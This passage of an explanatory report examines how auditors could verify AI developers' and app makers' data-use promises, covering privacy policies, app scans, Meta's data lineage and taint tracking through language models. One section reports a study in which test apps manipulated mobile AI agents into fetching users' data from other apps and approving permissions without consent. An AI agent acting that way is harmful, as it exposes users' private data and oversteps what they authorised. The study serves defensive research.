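Arkalakis and colleagues traced 59% of the undeclared collection to third-party libraries and 41% to the apps' own code. An honest mistake is more plausible when a library collects the data, especially as Khedkar and colleagues cite research showing that library makers' guidance doesn't always match what their code collects. Developers have less excuse for not knowing what their own code does, but they may still have misunderstood the form. Arkalakis and colleagues concluded that they could neither establish nor rule out malicious intent.

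Evidence of deception would have to show what the developer knew. Internal messages or a decision to leave a false declaration in place after someone pointed out the error could show this. A mismatch that lasted from March to June is much weaker evidence, because the developer may never have noticed it.

A mistaken declaration can still have legal consequences, because the FTC's test for deception does not require intent. An auditor can therefore report a false declaration to the developer or a regulator without first proving whether it was a mistake or a lie.

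## What AI developers say about user data, and how much their phone apps reveal

Google Play's form has no entry for training an AI model, so anyone who wants to know whether a chatbot's developer trains on conversations has to read the developer's own statements. These appear in privacy policies, help pages and notices inside the apps, and they don't always cover the same topics.

### Twenty-eight documents from six companies

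*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares what Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI tell chatbot users about their data. By some estimates, these companies have nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. For each company, the researchers started with the main privacy policy in force in May 2025 and followed its links to other documents about the chatbot. They then opened a new account and collected whatever the sign-up screens, chat window and settings linked to. They read the resulting 28 documents by hand, using a list of topics drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law.

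The researchers concluded that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default. The evidence for Amazon is thinner than for the others, because its privacy policies mention neither AI training nor chat data. The researchers relied on a notice in the chat window that Amazon may keep and review content to "provide, develop, and improve our services, including AI models". In their summary table, they list Amazon's practice as "not specified". They also list a way to opt out for Google in the table, but write in the text that neither Google nor Meta offered a clear one.

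No company's main policy could be relied on to describe all its data practices. To work out OpenAI's practices, the researchers needed six documents: the main policy, a data processing addendum and four pages of frequently asked questions. In nearly every case, a secondary document described a practice that the main policy left out. A tool like PoliCheck, which compares an app with its privacy policy, could therefore miss the sentence an auditor wants to test. Users can miss it too, because most companies email customers about substantial changes to the main policy but not about changes to the secondary documents.

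The statements also change. Wheeler (2025) recorded one change in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for Open Terms Archive, which tracks companies' terms. Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' conversations with its chatbot, Claude, only if they had opted in. Since then, it may do so unless they opt out. PPC Land reported a further revision of Anthropic's consumer policy, effective July 8, 2026. An auditor has to know which version applied on the day a conversation took place.

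### What the companies tell consumers and businesses

As of December 2026, OpenAI tells individual ChatGPT users that, depending on their settings, it may use their prompts, images and files, along with the model's responses, "to improve model performance". OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, says more directly that "we may use your content to train our models".

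The table compares the consumer terms of four companies. The entries for Google and Meta come from King and colleagues' study, and those two companies' terms may have changed since then.

| | OpenAI, 2026 | Anthropic, 2025–26 | Google, May 2025 | Meta, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on chats | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, if the user's setting allows it | Yes, by default | Yes, by default, along with posts, photos and captions |
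| Ways to avoid it | A setting, or a temporary chat | A setting, or an incognito chat | A temporary chat; other routes unclear | No clear route |
| Review of chats | Authorised staff and contractors may read chats for four reasons, one of which is to improve models | Anthropic may analyse chats flagged for safety review | Human reviewers read some chats | No clear statement, but reporters found contractors reading chats |
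| Retention | Deleted chats go within 30 days, with exceptions | 30 days if the user refuses training, five years otherwise | 18 months by default, but three years for reviewed chats | "As long as we need it" |

Some of the developers' statements about user data have large exceptions. OpenAI may keep a deleted chat beyond 30 days if it has already "de-identified" the chat and separated it from the user's account, or if it needs the chat for security or legal reasons. An opt-out from training applies only to new conversations.

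Anthropic can still train its models on some data from users who have opted out of training. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists three sources of such data: conversations flagged for safety review, material users submit through the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and programmes they have joined, such as one for testers. Pressing either button sends the whole conversation, which the company may keep for up to five years, according to its consumer help page *Is my data used for model training?*.

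Business customers get stronger promises. OpenAI says that by default it does not train on data from its business products, which include its programming interface (API) and several versions of ChatGPT, including those for companies, hospitals and schools. King and colleagues found that developers typically exclude business data from training. The same question can therefore be used for training by default when typed into a personal account, but not when typed into an employer's account. If both accounts use the same phone app, an analysis of its code would find the same data path for both.

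### Two claims written as rules

To check the promise to business customers, an auditor would have to turn it into a rule about sources and sinks. The table shows such a rule for that promise and for Anthropic's promise to consumers who have switched training off.

| Part of the rule | "Business inputs are not used for training unless the customer opts in" | "You can stop Anthropic from training on your chats" |
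|---|---|---|
| Source | Prompts and responses in the request logs of business accounts | Chats and coding sessions from accounts with the setting off |
| Sink | Any job that trains one of the developer's models | Any job that trains one of Anthropic's models |
| Exceptions | Data the customer has chosen to share, and feedback | Feedback, safety review, and programmes the user has joined |
| Step to remove identity | OpenAI reduces the personal information in its training datasets | Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID and filters or obscures sensitive data |

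The source for the business rule exists in a form an auditor could inspect. By default, OpenAI logs use of its API to watch for abuse and keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or safety requires it. The logs may contain prompts, responses and data computed from them, such as classifier outputs.

The main exception depends on the customer's settings. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* describes three switches, one for each kind of data in the title. All are off by default, and only an owner of the customer's organisation can turn them on, for every project or for selected ones. Some customers receive free usage in return for sharing.

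In symbols, a business record *r* may enter a training job only if

shared(*r*) or feedback(*r*),

where shared(*r*) means that the relevant switch was on for that project when the customer sent the record. Suppose a law firm has one project for contracts, with sharing off, and another for marketing, with sharing on. A marketing prompt in a training file is allowed. A contract prompt in the same file breaks the rule, unless someone at the firm submitted that conversation as feedback.

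Anthropic explicitly allows itself to use consumers' flagged conversations to train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces its usage rules. This permission does not clearly extend to training Claude itself, so a checker would have to know which model each job trains. The business version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* mentions only feedback, bug reports and customers who otherwise choose to allow training. An auditor should therefore let business data flow to a system that looks for abuse, but should question a job that trains a model on that data.

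The sink also needs a careful definition. Customers can pay to fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples), and a checker that treated every training job as a violation would flag these jobs even though the customers ordered them.

Limits on training can still apply to data after the developer removes a person's identity from it. A lawyer's prompt about a contract is still a business input after the developer deletes the lawyer's name, and OpenAI's promise has no exception for de-identified business data. A checker would therefore need two labels for each record, one for the person it describes and one for the terms that cover it. De-identification could clear the first label but should leave the second in place.

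The checker also needs the dates of the message, the user's choice and the training job, because their order can determine whether a promise was broken. Suppose a ChatGPT user writes a message in March and opts out in April, and OpenAI trains on the message in May. This would not break OpenAI's promise, which covers conversations after the opt-out. But if a Claude user deleted a conversation in April, training on it in May would break Anthropic's promise not to use deleted conversations in future training.

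### Words with more than one meaning

These rules still depend on words that have no agreed technical meaning.

| Word | Narrow reading | Broad reading | A case that divides them |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Train" | Adjusting the main chatbot model | Adjusting any model | The company uses a chat only to train an abuse detector |
| "Improve" | Training | Any work that makes the product better | An engineer reads a chat, notices a weakness and writes new training examples |
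| "De-identified" | The company has removed account details | Nobody could recognise the person from the text | A chat has no email address but names the user's employer and illness |

OpenAI tells businesses on some pages that it does not "train" on their data by default, and on others that it does not use the data to "improve" its models. The second promise is broader. OpenAI describes development as a series of stages that includes evaluation and improvement after a model's release. Using a customer's prompts to choose between two finished models would help improve the product without training either model.

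"De-linked", Anthropic's word for data with the user's ID removed, is easier to test than "de-identified", because an auditor could search the training files for IDs and email addresses. But King and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully anonymise chats, because the details people mention may identify them. In May 2025, Microsoft was more specific than most developers, saying that it removed names, phone numbers, addresses and similar details before training.

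The FTC can hold a company to any reasonable reading of its words, so an auditor could run the check under both readings and report which one failed.

### Scans of chatbot apps

The chatbot apps are easier to examine than the training jobs. Wairimu and Iwaya (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of AI-based Mobile Health Chatbots*, tested 16 Android apps that offer advice on health, fitness or mood. They used MobSF, a free scanner that lists an app's permissions and detects known trackers (other companies' code for purposes such as analytics and advertising). They did not trace data from sources to sinks.

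MobSF found trackers in 15 of the 16 apps. One app contained 15 trackers, though its policy named only the payment company Stripe and Google Play services. A scan like this shows that tracker code is present, but not whether it runs or what it sends.

The researchers also tried to run the apps. Three would not run in the test environment, and seven of the other 13 crashed often. The runs still revealed trackers that the scan had missed. The scan found six trackers in one app, which contacted 14 when it ran. Another app sent users' names, email addresses and locations to a company that delivers notifications, as the app's policy disclosed.

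Georgiou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What's On Your Mind?*, examined 25 mental-health and life-coaching apps in July and August 2026. They used MobSF to find trackers and a second tool to list permissions. In 24 of the apps, they found at least one tracker that the privacy policy did not name. Across all 25 apps, the policies named only 19 of 127 embedded trackers.

These omissions are weaker evidence of deception than they may seem. California's law requires companies to disclose categories of recipient, and the GDPR also allows categories, though official guidance says they should be specific. PoliCheck would count "analytics providers" as a vague disclosure, but the researchers in this study counted each unnamed tracker as a gap. They also did not determine what data each tracker received.

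Permissions are even less reliable. Of the 21 apps that requested access to the camera or microphone, 11 had a policy that failed to mention at least one of them. After the researchers contacted the developers, the maker of Limbic said its app never used the microphone. A customer support library had added the permission automatically. Noah's developer said its app did not use the camera permission it had declared.

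Georgiou and colleagues came closer to taint tracking by typing a distinctive made-up phrase into 12 apps and looking for it in the network traffic. This resembles attaching a label at a source and looking for it at a sink. The method works only if the app sends the phrase in a recognisable form and the researcher can decrypt the traffic. They found the phrase in traffic from five of the apps, and in each case it went to the app's own servers.

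The policies also varied on training. Four apps' policies said the developers trained AI on what users wrote, and two ruled it out. Seven others mentioned AI but not training. The recorded traffic could not confirm or contradict any of these statements.

### When an agent reads another app's screen

Some AI apps, called mobile agents, operate other apps on the user's behalf. They read the screen, decide what to do and then tap or type. An agent asked to check on a refund might, for example, open a shopping app, find the order and report the refund's status.

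Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Asked for My Data?*, tested whether a malicious app could use an agent to obtain data from other apps. They built test apps that required unrelated personal data to complete an ordinary task. They tried nine agents and five language models across 83 scenarios on Android, iOS and Huawei's HarmonyOS. The test apps obtained the data in 13,835 of 14,650 runs (94.4%).

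The researchers planted the data and designed the apps to request it, so the result shows how easily agents can leak data, not how often published apps exploit them. In a smaller test with one agent, an explicit instruction not to fetch personal data from other apps cut the success rate from 94% to 50%.

Ordinary taint analysis has difficulty finding this kind of leak. Suppose an agent reads a phone number on the screen of a contacts app and types it into a shopping app. The contacts app only displays the number, and the shopping app receives it through a text box, as if the user had typed it. Neither app's code contains a path from Android's method for reading contacts to the network.

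The agent's code doesn't contain such a path either. It receives the number as part of a screenshot, or through the accessibility features that describe a screen's contents to other software. An analyst could add these to the list of sources, but a screenshot may contain a bank balance, a private message or nothing sensitive. Labelling every screenshot with every type of data would cause over-tainting, in which so much data carries a label that the labels no longer distinguish anything.

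Wu and colleagues also tested two other routes. In one, the agent used the phone's sharing function to send an item to the malicious app. FlowDroid can treat incoming messages from other apps as sources, but the receiving app's code may not show what those messages contain. In the other, the agent granted the malicious app a permission, such as access to contacts. FlowDroid would be more likely to detect this leak, because the app then calls a method on the usual list of sources. But it could not detect that the agent had approved the request without the user's agreement.

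The researchers submitted their 83 test apps to four security scanners, including MobSF, and none flagged any of them. MobSF could not process the HarmonyOS apps. This result shows the limits of scanning an app package for known threats. It does not measure how well taint analysis would perform, because the researchers did not run FlowDroid or any other taint analyser.

Blocking screenshots only partly prevents leaks. With one language model, it reduced the success rate for data held in specially built apps from 98.5% to 54%. It stopped every leak on HarmonyOS and more than half of those on Android, but none on iOS. Some agents could still read the screen another way, so a list of taint sources would be incomplete if it covered only screenshots.

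### Where the view from the phone ends

Georgiou and colleagues could observe only the first hop from the phone. Two of the apps they studied show how much the destination of that hop matters.

Rocky, a coaching app, turns each of its messages into speech by sending the text directly from the phone to Amazon. Its policy mentions neither Amazon nor speech synthesis. Because the app contacts Amazon itself, the researchers could see both the recipient and the text.

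Rosebud, a journaling app, sends entries to its own servers, which then contact the AI models. The researchers could not observe those requests. They found that the app downloads a list of models that includes Google's Gemma, although Rosebud's policy names only OpenAI, Anthropic and Groq as AI providers. This doesn't prove that Google receives journal entries, since other companies can run Gemma on their own computers.

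An AI developer's chatbot app usually works like Rosebud, except that the first server to receive the data belongs to the company that might train on it. Suppose, as before, that 20% of companies' denials are false. An auditor would find the path from the text box to the server whether or not the company trained on the prompt, so the check would leave the chance that the company's denial was false at 20%.

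An audit of the phone can show whether the app also sends prompts to an advertiser, or whether turning training off makes the app send the new setting to the server. It can't show whether the training system applies that setting, whether an employee reads the chat, or when the company deletes it.

### Laws that ask for facts outsiders can't check

Disclosure laws could fill some of this gap, but only if someone can verify the disclosures. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that current laws often fail in three ways: they require information that doesn't serve their stated goal, provide too little enforcement, and rely on the assumption that publishing information will change what companies do.

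California's AB 2013 illustrates the first two problems. The law requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. A developer could truthfully answer "yes" without telling users whether their own chats were included. To find out, a user would need to be able to submit a document and be told whether it was in the training data, which Shen and colleagues call membership access. They found no current policy that requires this, and note that it could be costly and reveal trade secrets. Even then, someone would need access to the training data to check the answers.

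AB 2013 doesn't assign enforcement to a particular agency or discuss audits. Shen and colleagues expect enforcement to rely on California's unfair competition law, which caps penalties at $2,500 per violation. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A developer in California might decide that an incomplete summary is safer than a full one, because admitting that it used personal or copyrighted data could lead to a more expensive lawsuit.

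Shen and colleagues compare these laws with food labelling. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The government later abandoned random checks. A laboratory can still buy a product and measure its vitamins, but querying a finished AI model can't reveal whether people consented to the use of their data. Tests of whether a model was trained on a particular record are also limited.

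On the third problem, the impact of disclosure, they point out that consumers need an alternative to switch to. If every leading chatbot trains on chats by default, users have little to choose between, even with clearer notices. They also expect few consumers to read detailed disclosures, and suggest writing them for journalists, researchers and other intermediaries who can interpret them.

Shen and colleagues recommend that lawmakers not require unverifiable disclosures unless they also create a way to support verification. There is still a case for requiring some of them, because a specific false statement can become evidence of deception if a leak or investigation later reveals the truth. A company that had said nothing would be harder to hold to account.

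Outsiders also cannot verify many of these facts without access to the developer's systems. To test the promise to business customers, an inspector would need the request logs, the history of each customer's sharing settings and a record of the files each training job read. The developer would hold all of these, and tracing the links between them is a problem of data lineage, the record of which datasets and models came from which others.

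## Tracing data from product to training job inside a company

With complete data lineage, a company could look up whether a table of user data had fed a particular training job. Since 2024, Meta's engineering posts have described a system meant to make this possible. The posts are Meta's own account, but they are detailed enough to show how a flow check can work on servers and where it could fail.

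### The problem Meta set out to solve

In 2021, privacy engineers in Facebook's advertising business wrote a document advising the company's leaders on coming privacy laws. It leaked the following year. *Facebook Doesn't Know What It Does With Your Data* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2022) reported the engineers' main admission, that Facebook didn't know where all its user data went or what it was doing with it. They compared the data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake, and wrote that they couldn't confidently make commitments such as "we will not use X data for Y purpose" (reproduced in FlowingData, 2022).

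According to a line from the document quoted in *Leak Reveals Facebook Data Management At Odds with GDPR* (Carroll, 2022), certain opt-out data "is used in training but not in ranking or targeting". Someone who had opted out might have expected all three uses to stop. The engineers thought it would take several years to build an efficient way to filter out these users.

At a court hearing in March 2022, a neutral expert asked two senior Facebook engineers where 55 of the company's systems might store personal data. One of them, Eugene Zarashow, said he would be surprised if any single person could answer conclusively, and that the code was often its own design document. Vice's *Facebook Engineers Admit They Don’t Know What They Do With Your Data* reports Meta's reply that, with systems this sophisticated, nobody should expect one engineer to know where every piece of data is. IAPP, an association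 of privacy professionals, reported that a spokesperson had also called it "simply inaccurate to conclude" from the leaked document that Facebook couldn't comply with privacy laws.

The document and the testimony show that Facebook had trouble knowing whether it was keeping its promises, but not that it broke a particular one.

At the time, Facebook relied on checks at single points. Engineers wrote `if` statements into the code or restricted who could open a dataset. When a job copied data into a new table, someone had to make sure the copy had the right restrictions. Meta explains in its introduction to a newer system, Privacy Aware Infrastructure, that this became unworkable across millions of datasets and other "data assets". The newer system's two main parts are data lineage, which finds where data goes, and Policy Zones, which block uses that Meta's rules forbid.

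### From a dating profile to a model

Meta's post on lineage follows one piece of data, the religion that someone enters in a Facebook Dating profile. Meta says it uses this to suggest matches but not to personalise its other products. Outsiders can rarely test a purpose limit like this, but Meta's engineers can see which job or model receives the data and what the company built it to do.

Before tracing any data, Meta had to list its data assets, record their structure and label their contents, for example by noting that a column called "identity" holds religions. This took several years. Tracing would miss sensitive data in an unlabelled column, just as FlowDroid misses data from a method that isn't on its list of sources.

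The phone sends the user's religion to a web server, which writes it to a log and a database. Meta looks for these flows in two ways. One is static analysis of the server's code, which maps the routes the data could take and estimates how likely each one is to be real. Like FlowDroid, this analysis can report routes through code that never runs.

The other tool, Privacy Probes, examines real requests. It captures the data that arrives at a source and the data the server writes to each sink during the same request, then compares them. The table shows Meta's three examples.

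| What the server received | What it wrote to a log | Match | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Atheist" | "Atheist" | Exact | High |
| "Buddhist" | A longer record containing "religion: Buddhist" | One contains the other | High |
| "Catholic" and "Christian" | "count: 2" | None | Low |

In the last row, the program counted the religions and logged only the total, 2. A taint rule could follow this flow, because the program computed the total from tainted data. But we can't tell this 2 from a 2 that came from somewhere else just by comparing values. The comparison would also fail if the program replaced each religion with a code number, even though the codes would reveal much more than a count.

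Meta sends low-confidence pairs to human reviewers, along with every other pairing of a source and a sink in the same request. A request with 10 sources and 20 sinks has 200 pairs, even if the data moved between only one of those pairs.

The probes also examine only a sample of requests, and Meta doesn't give the sampling rate. If they checked one request in 1,000, and a rarely used feature copied users' religions into the wrong log 500 times, the chance of missing all 500 would be 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. Static analysis might still find the data's path to that log.

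From the log, the data can move to Meta's data warehouse, a very large store where jobs combine and transform tables. Most of these jobs use SQL, a language for database queries. Meta saves the queries that run and analyses their text. One of its examples would look roughly like this:

```
INSERT INTO safety_training_tbl
SELECT user_id AS target_user_id, religion AS target_religion
FROM safety_log_tbl
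```

An analyser can use this text to trace `religion` in one table to `target_religion` in another. It doesn't need to compare values, so it could also trace the data through a query that counted religions.

Jobs written in ordinary code are harder to analyse because they may read one table and write another in separate operations. Meta links the read to the write through details they share, such as the job's identifier. This shows that a job read the religion table and then wrote something, but not that the religion data affected what it wrote.

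The last stage is training, where a job has a configuration file that lists what it uses. In Meta's example, the file links a table, `dating_training_tbl`, and a feature (a value that a model uses to make predictions), `DATING_USER_RELIGION_SCORE`, to a model called `dating_ranking_model`. Meta also records data as the training software loads it, which could reveal an input missing from the file.

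This model suggests matches, so Meta's promise allows the flow. A link from the same feature to a model that ranks posts in Facebook's main feed would break the promise.

Meta's examples illustrate how each stage works, but they don't form one continuous path, because the tables in the warehouse query are not the ones in the training file.

The full lineage graph covers every kind of data, so engineers still have to pick out the part that contains religions. They work outward from the source. At each low-confidence link, an engineer or an automatic rule determines whether the data beyond it still includes religions. Excluding a table also excludes everything computed from it, which saves a lot of work, but one wrong exclusion could leave out a whole branch of the graph. Meta uses Policy Zones as an additional safeguard.

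### Blocking forbidden uses

Policy Zones is a form of information-flow control, so it can stop a forbidden flow as well as record it. Meta explains it with an imaginary rule that banana data may go into smoothies and fruit baskets but not banana bread. Engineers label the banana database, and the software checks where the data goes whenever a program reads it. If the software flags a flow, an engineer can label the destination as banana data too, block the flow, or declare that no banana data passes through it.

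A new rule starts in "logging mode", which records violations without stopping them. Engineers switch the rule to enforcement once they have dealt with the violations. An auditor would need to know when enforcement began, because a label alone doesn't show that the software was blocking violations.

The central principle, according to Meta's post on the data warehouse, is that restrictions on derived data must be at least as strict as those on the original. Let *P*(*x*) be the set of purposes that the rules allow for input *x*. In simplified form, a job with purpose *p* may read inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ only if

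*p* ∈ *P*(*x*₁) ∩ *P*(*x*₂) ∩ … ∩ *P*(*x*ₙ).

Suppose a job reads a table of users' religions that Meta may use only for dating, and a table of liked pages that Meta may use for dating or for ranking the main feed. The job would be allowed to train a dating model but not a feed-ranking model.

Meta applies this check before a warehouse query runs. One program extracts the query's inputs and outputs, and another compares them with the rules. If the rules allow the flow, the second program issues a cryptographically signed token, which the warehouse checks before it gives access to the tables. Meta reports analysing tens of millions of flows a day.

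Labels follow data into AI training in a similar way. Meta's example is a spam filter that learns from information about messages, such as delivery times, but not their contents. The training job reads a table labelled `MESSAGING_DATA`, inherits that label and passes it to everything it produces, including the finished model. If engineers later used that model as the starting point for another, the new model should inherit the label too.

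The check depends partly on people. Each model has a "model type" that describes its business purpose, and engineers can override the labels that the software infers. If someone registered a feed-ranking model as a dating model, the check could approve a forbidden use. Meta restricts who can create, attach or remove labels, but it doesn't report how often it finds wrong labels.

Labels can also spread too far. By default, a job that reads restricted data passes the label to all its output, even if the data had no effect on the result. Meta calls this form of over-tainting "label creep". To prevent it, engineers can "reclassify" an output so that it no longer carries the label. Depending on the label, this may require an expert's review or a technique such as differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change a result.

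*Shai* (2018), a research design for data retrieval systems, instead handles these exceptions within each policy, through a "declassify" rule that sets out in advance who may read derived data. Meta also started with more detailed policies, but its engineers found them very hard to understand and debug, so the company switched to simple labels and moved the exceptions into a separate system. An auditor would also have to examine that system, because each reclassification ends the tracking of a restriction.

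A table may contain chats from both people who allow training and people who refuse it. Policy Zones checks training jobs without examining each row, so the job itself has to filter the rows by each person's choice. Meta says its software can require a job to have made this consent check, and that its systems perform trillions of such checks an hour. *Shai* instead lets each piece of data have its own policy.

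### AI glasses and language models

In a 2025 post, Meta described extending the system to its AI glasses, whose wearers can ask questions about what the camera sees. For each call to a large language model, Meta can record the input, the output and which checkpoint (a saved version of a model) the app used. It also links warehouse tables to the training jobs that use them and to the checkpoints those jobs produce. A training job that uses protected data from the glasses starts only if all its training data is permitted for that purpose. Otherwise, engineers have to fix the problem first.

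The lineage graph represents a checkpoint as a single node. The link from a table to a checkpoint shows that the data went into training, but not what the model retained. The link would look the same whether the model had memorised a wearer's address or retained nothing recognisable from the recording.

This doesn't affect the claim "we do not train on your conversations", which is about what goes into training. It matters for a promise that a model won't reveal what someone said, though lineage could still help by identifying the checkpoints that need testing.

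Labelling a model's output is more difficult. If labels pass from the training data to the model and then to everything it writes, a chatbot trained on thousands of restricted datasets would attach all their labels to every reply, including replies unrelated to the restricted data. The company could avoid this by dropping the labels after training, but restricted information could then appear in replies unlabelled. To know which labels apply to a particular reply, the company would have to trace the training data's influence inside the model as it runs.

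### A chat that becomes synthetic training text

A hypothetical example shows how a label could get lost. A user who has opted out of training tells a chatbot that her daughter has coeliac disease and that the school won't change her lunches. Model A summarises the chat as "Parent needs help getting a child's medical diet accommodated". A job adds the summary to a table of synthetic (model-written) text, and the company trains Model B on that table.

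Under Meta's principle, the summary should have the same restrictions as the chat it comes from, even though the company could argue that it trained on Model A's words and not the user's. The table shows the records needed to carry the label to Model B.

| Step | Record that carries the label | What the graph shows without it |
|---|---|---|
| The app saves the chat | The label on the log, copied to the warehouse table | Unrestricted data |
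| A job sends the chat to Model A | The job's reading of the table, linked to the model call | A call with no known source |
| Model A returns the summary | A link between the call's input and its response | Text that appears to come only from Model A |
| The job saves the summary | An identifier shared by the response and the new table | A table with no connection to the chat |
| Model B trains on the table | The training file or a log of the data loaded | A model that never used the table |

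Comparing values would not repair a missing link. The summary shares almost no words with the chat, so the comparison would fail as it did for "count: 2".

Omissions at the third and fourth steps would be especially easy to overlook, because each system's own records could still be accurate. One system's records would show a chat going into Model A, and another's would show a table of Model A's writing going into Model B, but nothing would connect the two. Early versions of FlowDroid could similarly report two halves of a leak between app screens without joining them. Policy Zones would find no restriction on the table and would let the training start.

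Meta's design provides for each of these records. It logs the inputs and responses of model calls, and it logs related reads and writes under a common key, even for jobs that don't use SQL. If all of this worked, the label would reach the synthetic text and Policy Zones would block the training job. But in its post on the warehouse, Meta acknowledges gaps in tracking some jobs written in ordinary code, and it keeps their data separate instead. None of the posts works through a case in which a model's response becomes training data.

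An engineer could also remove the label deliberately, reasoning that the summary names nobody. But a promise to keep the content out of training still covers that summary, just as it covers de-identified business data.

It also matters whether the job removes opted-out users' chats before or after it strips out user IDs. Suppose it handles 1,000 chats, 300 of them from users who have opted out. If it removes those 300 first, none of the 700 summaries it produces will draw on them. If it summarises all 1,000 and strips out the user IDs to protect privacy, nobody can tell which 300 summaries to remove. If each summary combined five chats chosen at random, only about 17% (0.7⁵) of the summaries would contain nothing from a user who had opted out.

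### How much weight Meta's account can bear

None of Meta's engineering posts gives the precision or recall of its lineage system. Meta says it measures coverage but publishes no figure. Its post on the glasses describes lineage as a way to "prove policy adherence", but lineage can do that only if the graph contains every relevant flow. InfoQ's *Tracking and Controlling Data Flows at Scale in GenAI* covers the same system but relies on Meta's engineers' account of it.

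A 2020 FTC order requires independent assessments of Meta's wider privacy programme, with an initial one followed by one every two years. *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'* (Swift, 2021) reports on the first, in which the consulting firm Protiviti found that the programme had its foundations in place but needed "substantial additional work". Facebook and the FTC redacted the details.

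In 2023, the FTC cited the assessor's findings and said the programme's deficiencies posed substantial risks to the public. Meta replied in *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) that the assessment covered only the first six months, and that it had since assigned over 800 engineers to rebuild parts of its infrastructure. All of this predates the engineering posts, so it can't show how well the system they describe works.

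A witness quoted in the FTC's heavily redacted *Preliminary Finding of Facts in Support of the Order to Show Cause* testified that knowing "for sure that this data was never used in this feature" requires working through the "long tail" of less-used systems. A lineage system that covered only the busiest 95% of jobs could therefore miss the data flow in question.

Meta (2026) made a similar point in its March 2026 report on compliance with the EU's Digital Markets Act. It wrote that it was building controls that "demonstrate a negative", namely that it doesn't misuse business customers' private data to compete with them. PPC Land notes that Meta also published a summary of an independently audited report on how it profiles consumers, which is a separate subject from the accuracy of its data lineage.

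In February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that workers in Kenya, employed by a contractor called Sama, were labelling footage from Meta's glasses to train the company's AI. The workers described seeing people undressing and using the toilet. Fortune (2026) linked this review to users who had opted into sharing data for AI training. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses* reports that Meta ended Sama's contract less than two months later, saying that Sama didn't meet its standards.

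A US lawsuit alleges that Meta advertised the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" without adequately disclosing the review. On August 31, the plaintiffs expanded the suit to cover bystanders recorded by the glasses. Hong (2026), in *‘Feeding the beast’*, quotes Meta as saying that it disagrees with the allegations, that it may review what people share with its AI to improve its products, and that it filters the data to help remove identifying information. No court has ruled on the claims.

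These reports don't show that Policy Zones failed. If Meta's rules allowed contractors to label the footage, the system would have let the footage through and recorded the flow as permitted. The software enforces the company's interpretation of its promise, which may differ from what a wearer understood. A bystander may not have an account with a consent setting for the software to check.

Human labelling can break lineage in the same way as Model A's summary. If a worker watches a video and types "kitchen", nothing in that word matches the video file. Lineage survives only if the software links the worker's answer to the recording.

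The posts describe only Meta's systems, so they aren't evidence of how well OpenAI or Anthropic can track chats. An auditor with access to any developer's systems could test its lineage graph by planting records and checking whether the graph traces them into training. If it traced all 50 planted records, the auditor could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 6% of similar flows, since 0.94⁵⁰ is just under 5%. The planted records would have to include summaries and counts as well as exact copies, and the auditor would still need separate proof that the company's logs of what it trained on were accurate.

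## Following data through a running language model

Lineage records can show that a user's chat went into a language model and that a reply came out, but not whether the reply reveals anything from the chat. An analyser has the same limitation when a phone app calls a model.

### A diary app with a mood score

Suppose the developer of the diary app stops sending the user's location and adds a mood score. Each entry now has a `text` field for what the user writes. When the user closes the app, a language model stored on the phone rates the entry from 1 to 10, and the app sends only the score:

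```
 9    void onStop() {
10      String mood = model.run(RATE_MOOD, today.place, today.text);
11      net.send(mood);
12    }
```

`RATE_MOOD` is a fixed instruction. The developer claims that "your location never leaves your phone" and "nothing you write leaves your phone". Because the model runs on the phone, giving it the entry doesn't contradict either claim. Whether the claims are true depends on what the score reveals.

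FlowDroid can follow both fields as far as line 10, but then needs a rule for labelling what `model.run` returns. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two simple rules that analysers use. The clean-output rule gives the model's output no labels, while the merge rule gives it the labels of every input. The table shows what FlowDroid would report under each rule if the developer changed the instruction.

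| Instruction to the model | What the server learns | Clean-output rule | Merge rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the user's mood | A number from 1 to 10 | No flow | Place and text reach the network |
| Repeat the text word for word | Everything the user wrote | No flow | Place and text reach the network |
| Reply "OK" whatever the entry contains | Nothing | No flow | Place and text reach the network |

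The clean-output rule misses even a word-for-word copy. The merge rule catches every leak, but it gives the same report for a full copy as for a fixed reply. It also flags a leak of the location through the mood score, which is probably a false alarm unless the model gives lower scores to people in hospitals.

The merge rule is usually right about a single call. Xu and colleagues examined calls to language models in open-source programs from 2,103 families of code repositories. For 12–14% of the inputs, the output neither reflected the input's content nor depended on it. But errors build up when one model's output becomes another's input. If each of five calls in a row had an independent 13% chance of dropping the data, a label carried through all five would be correct only about half the time (0.87⁵).

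### Why the usual rules don't help inside a model

FlowDroid's rules apply to assignments, calls and fields. A language model also runs as a program, but a short and repetitive one. It turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds the results and repeats this through many layers. The weights contain what the model has learned, so no line of the program reads `if (text.contains("cried")) score = 2`. With different weights, the same code could run a mood model or a translation model.

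An analyser could still apply FlowDroid's rule for addition, under which one tainted input taints the result, but this would soon taint everything. Most language models are transformers, which move information between tokens through attention. At each position, attention computes a weighted average of what the model has stored for that position and earlier ones. Suppose the weights are 0.9 for the diary text, 0.0999 for the instruction and 0.0001 for the place. Under the taint rule, any nonzero weight passes on taint, so the place taints the result as much as the text does. Standard attention gives every earlier token some weight, however small, so the analyser would reach the same result as the merge rule with much more work.

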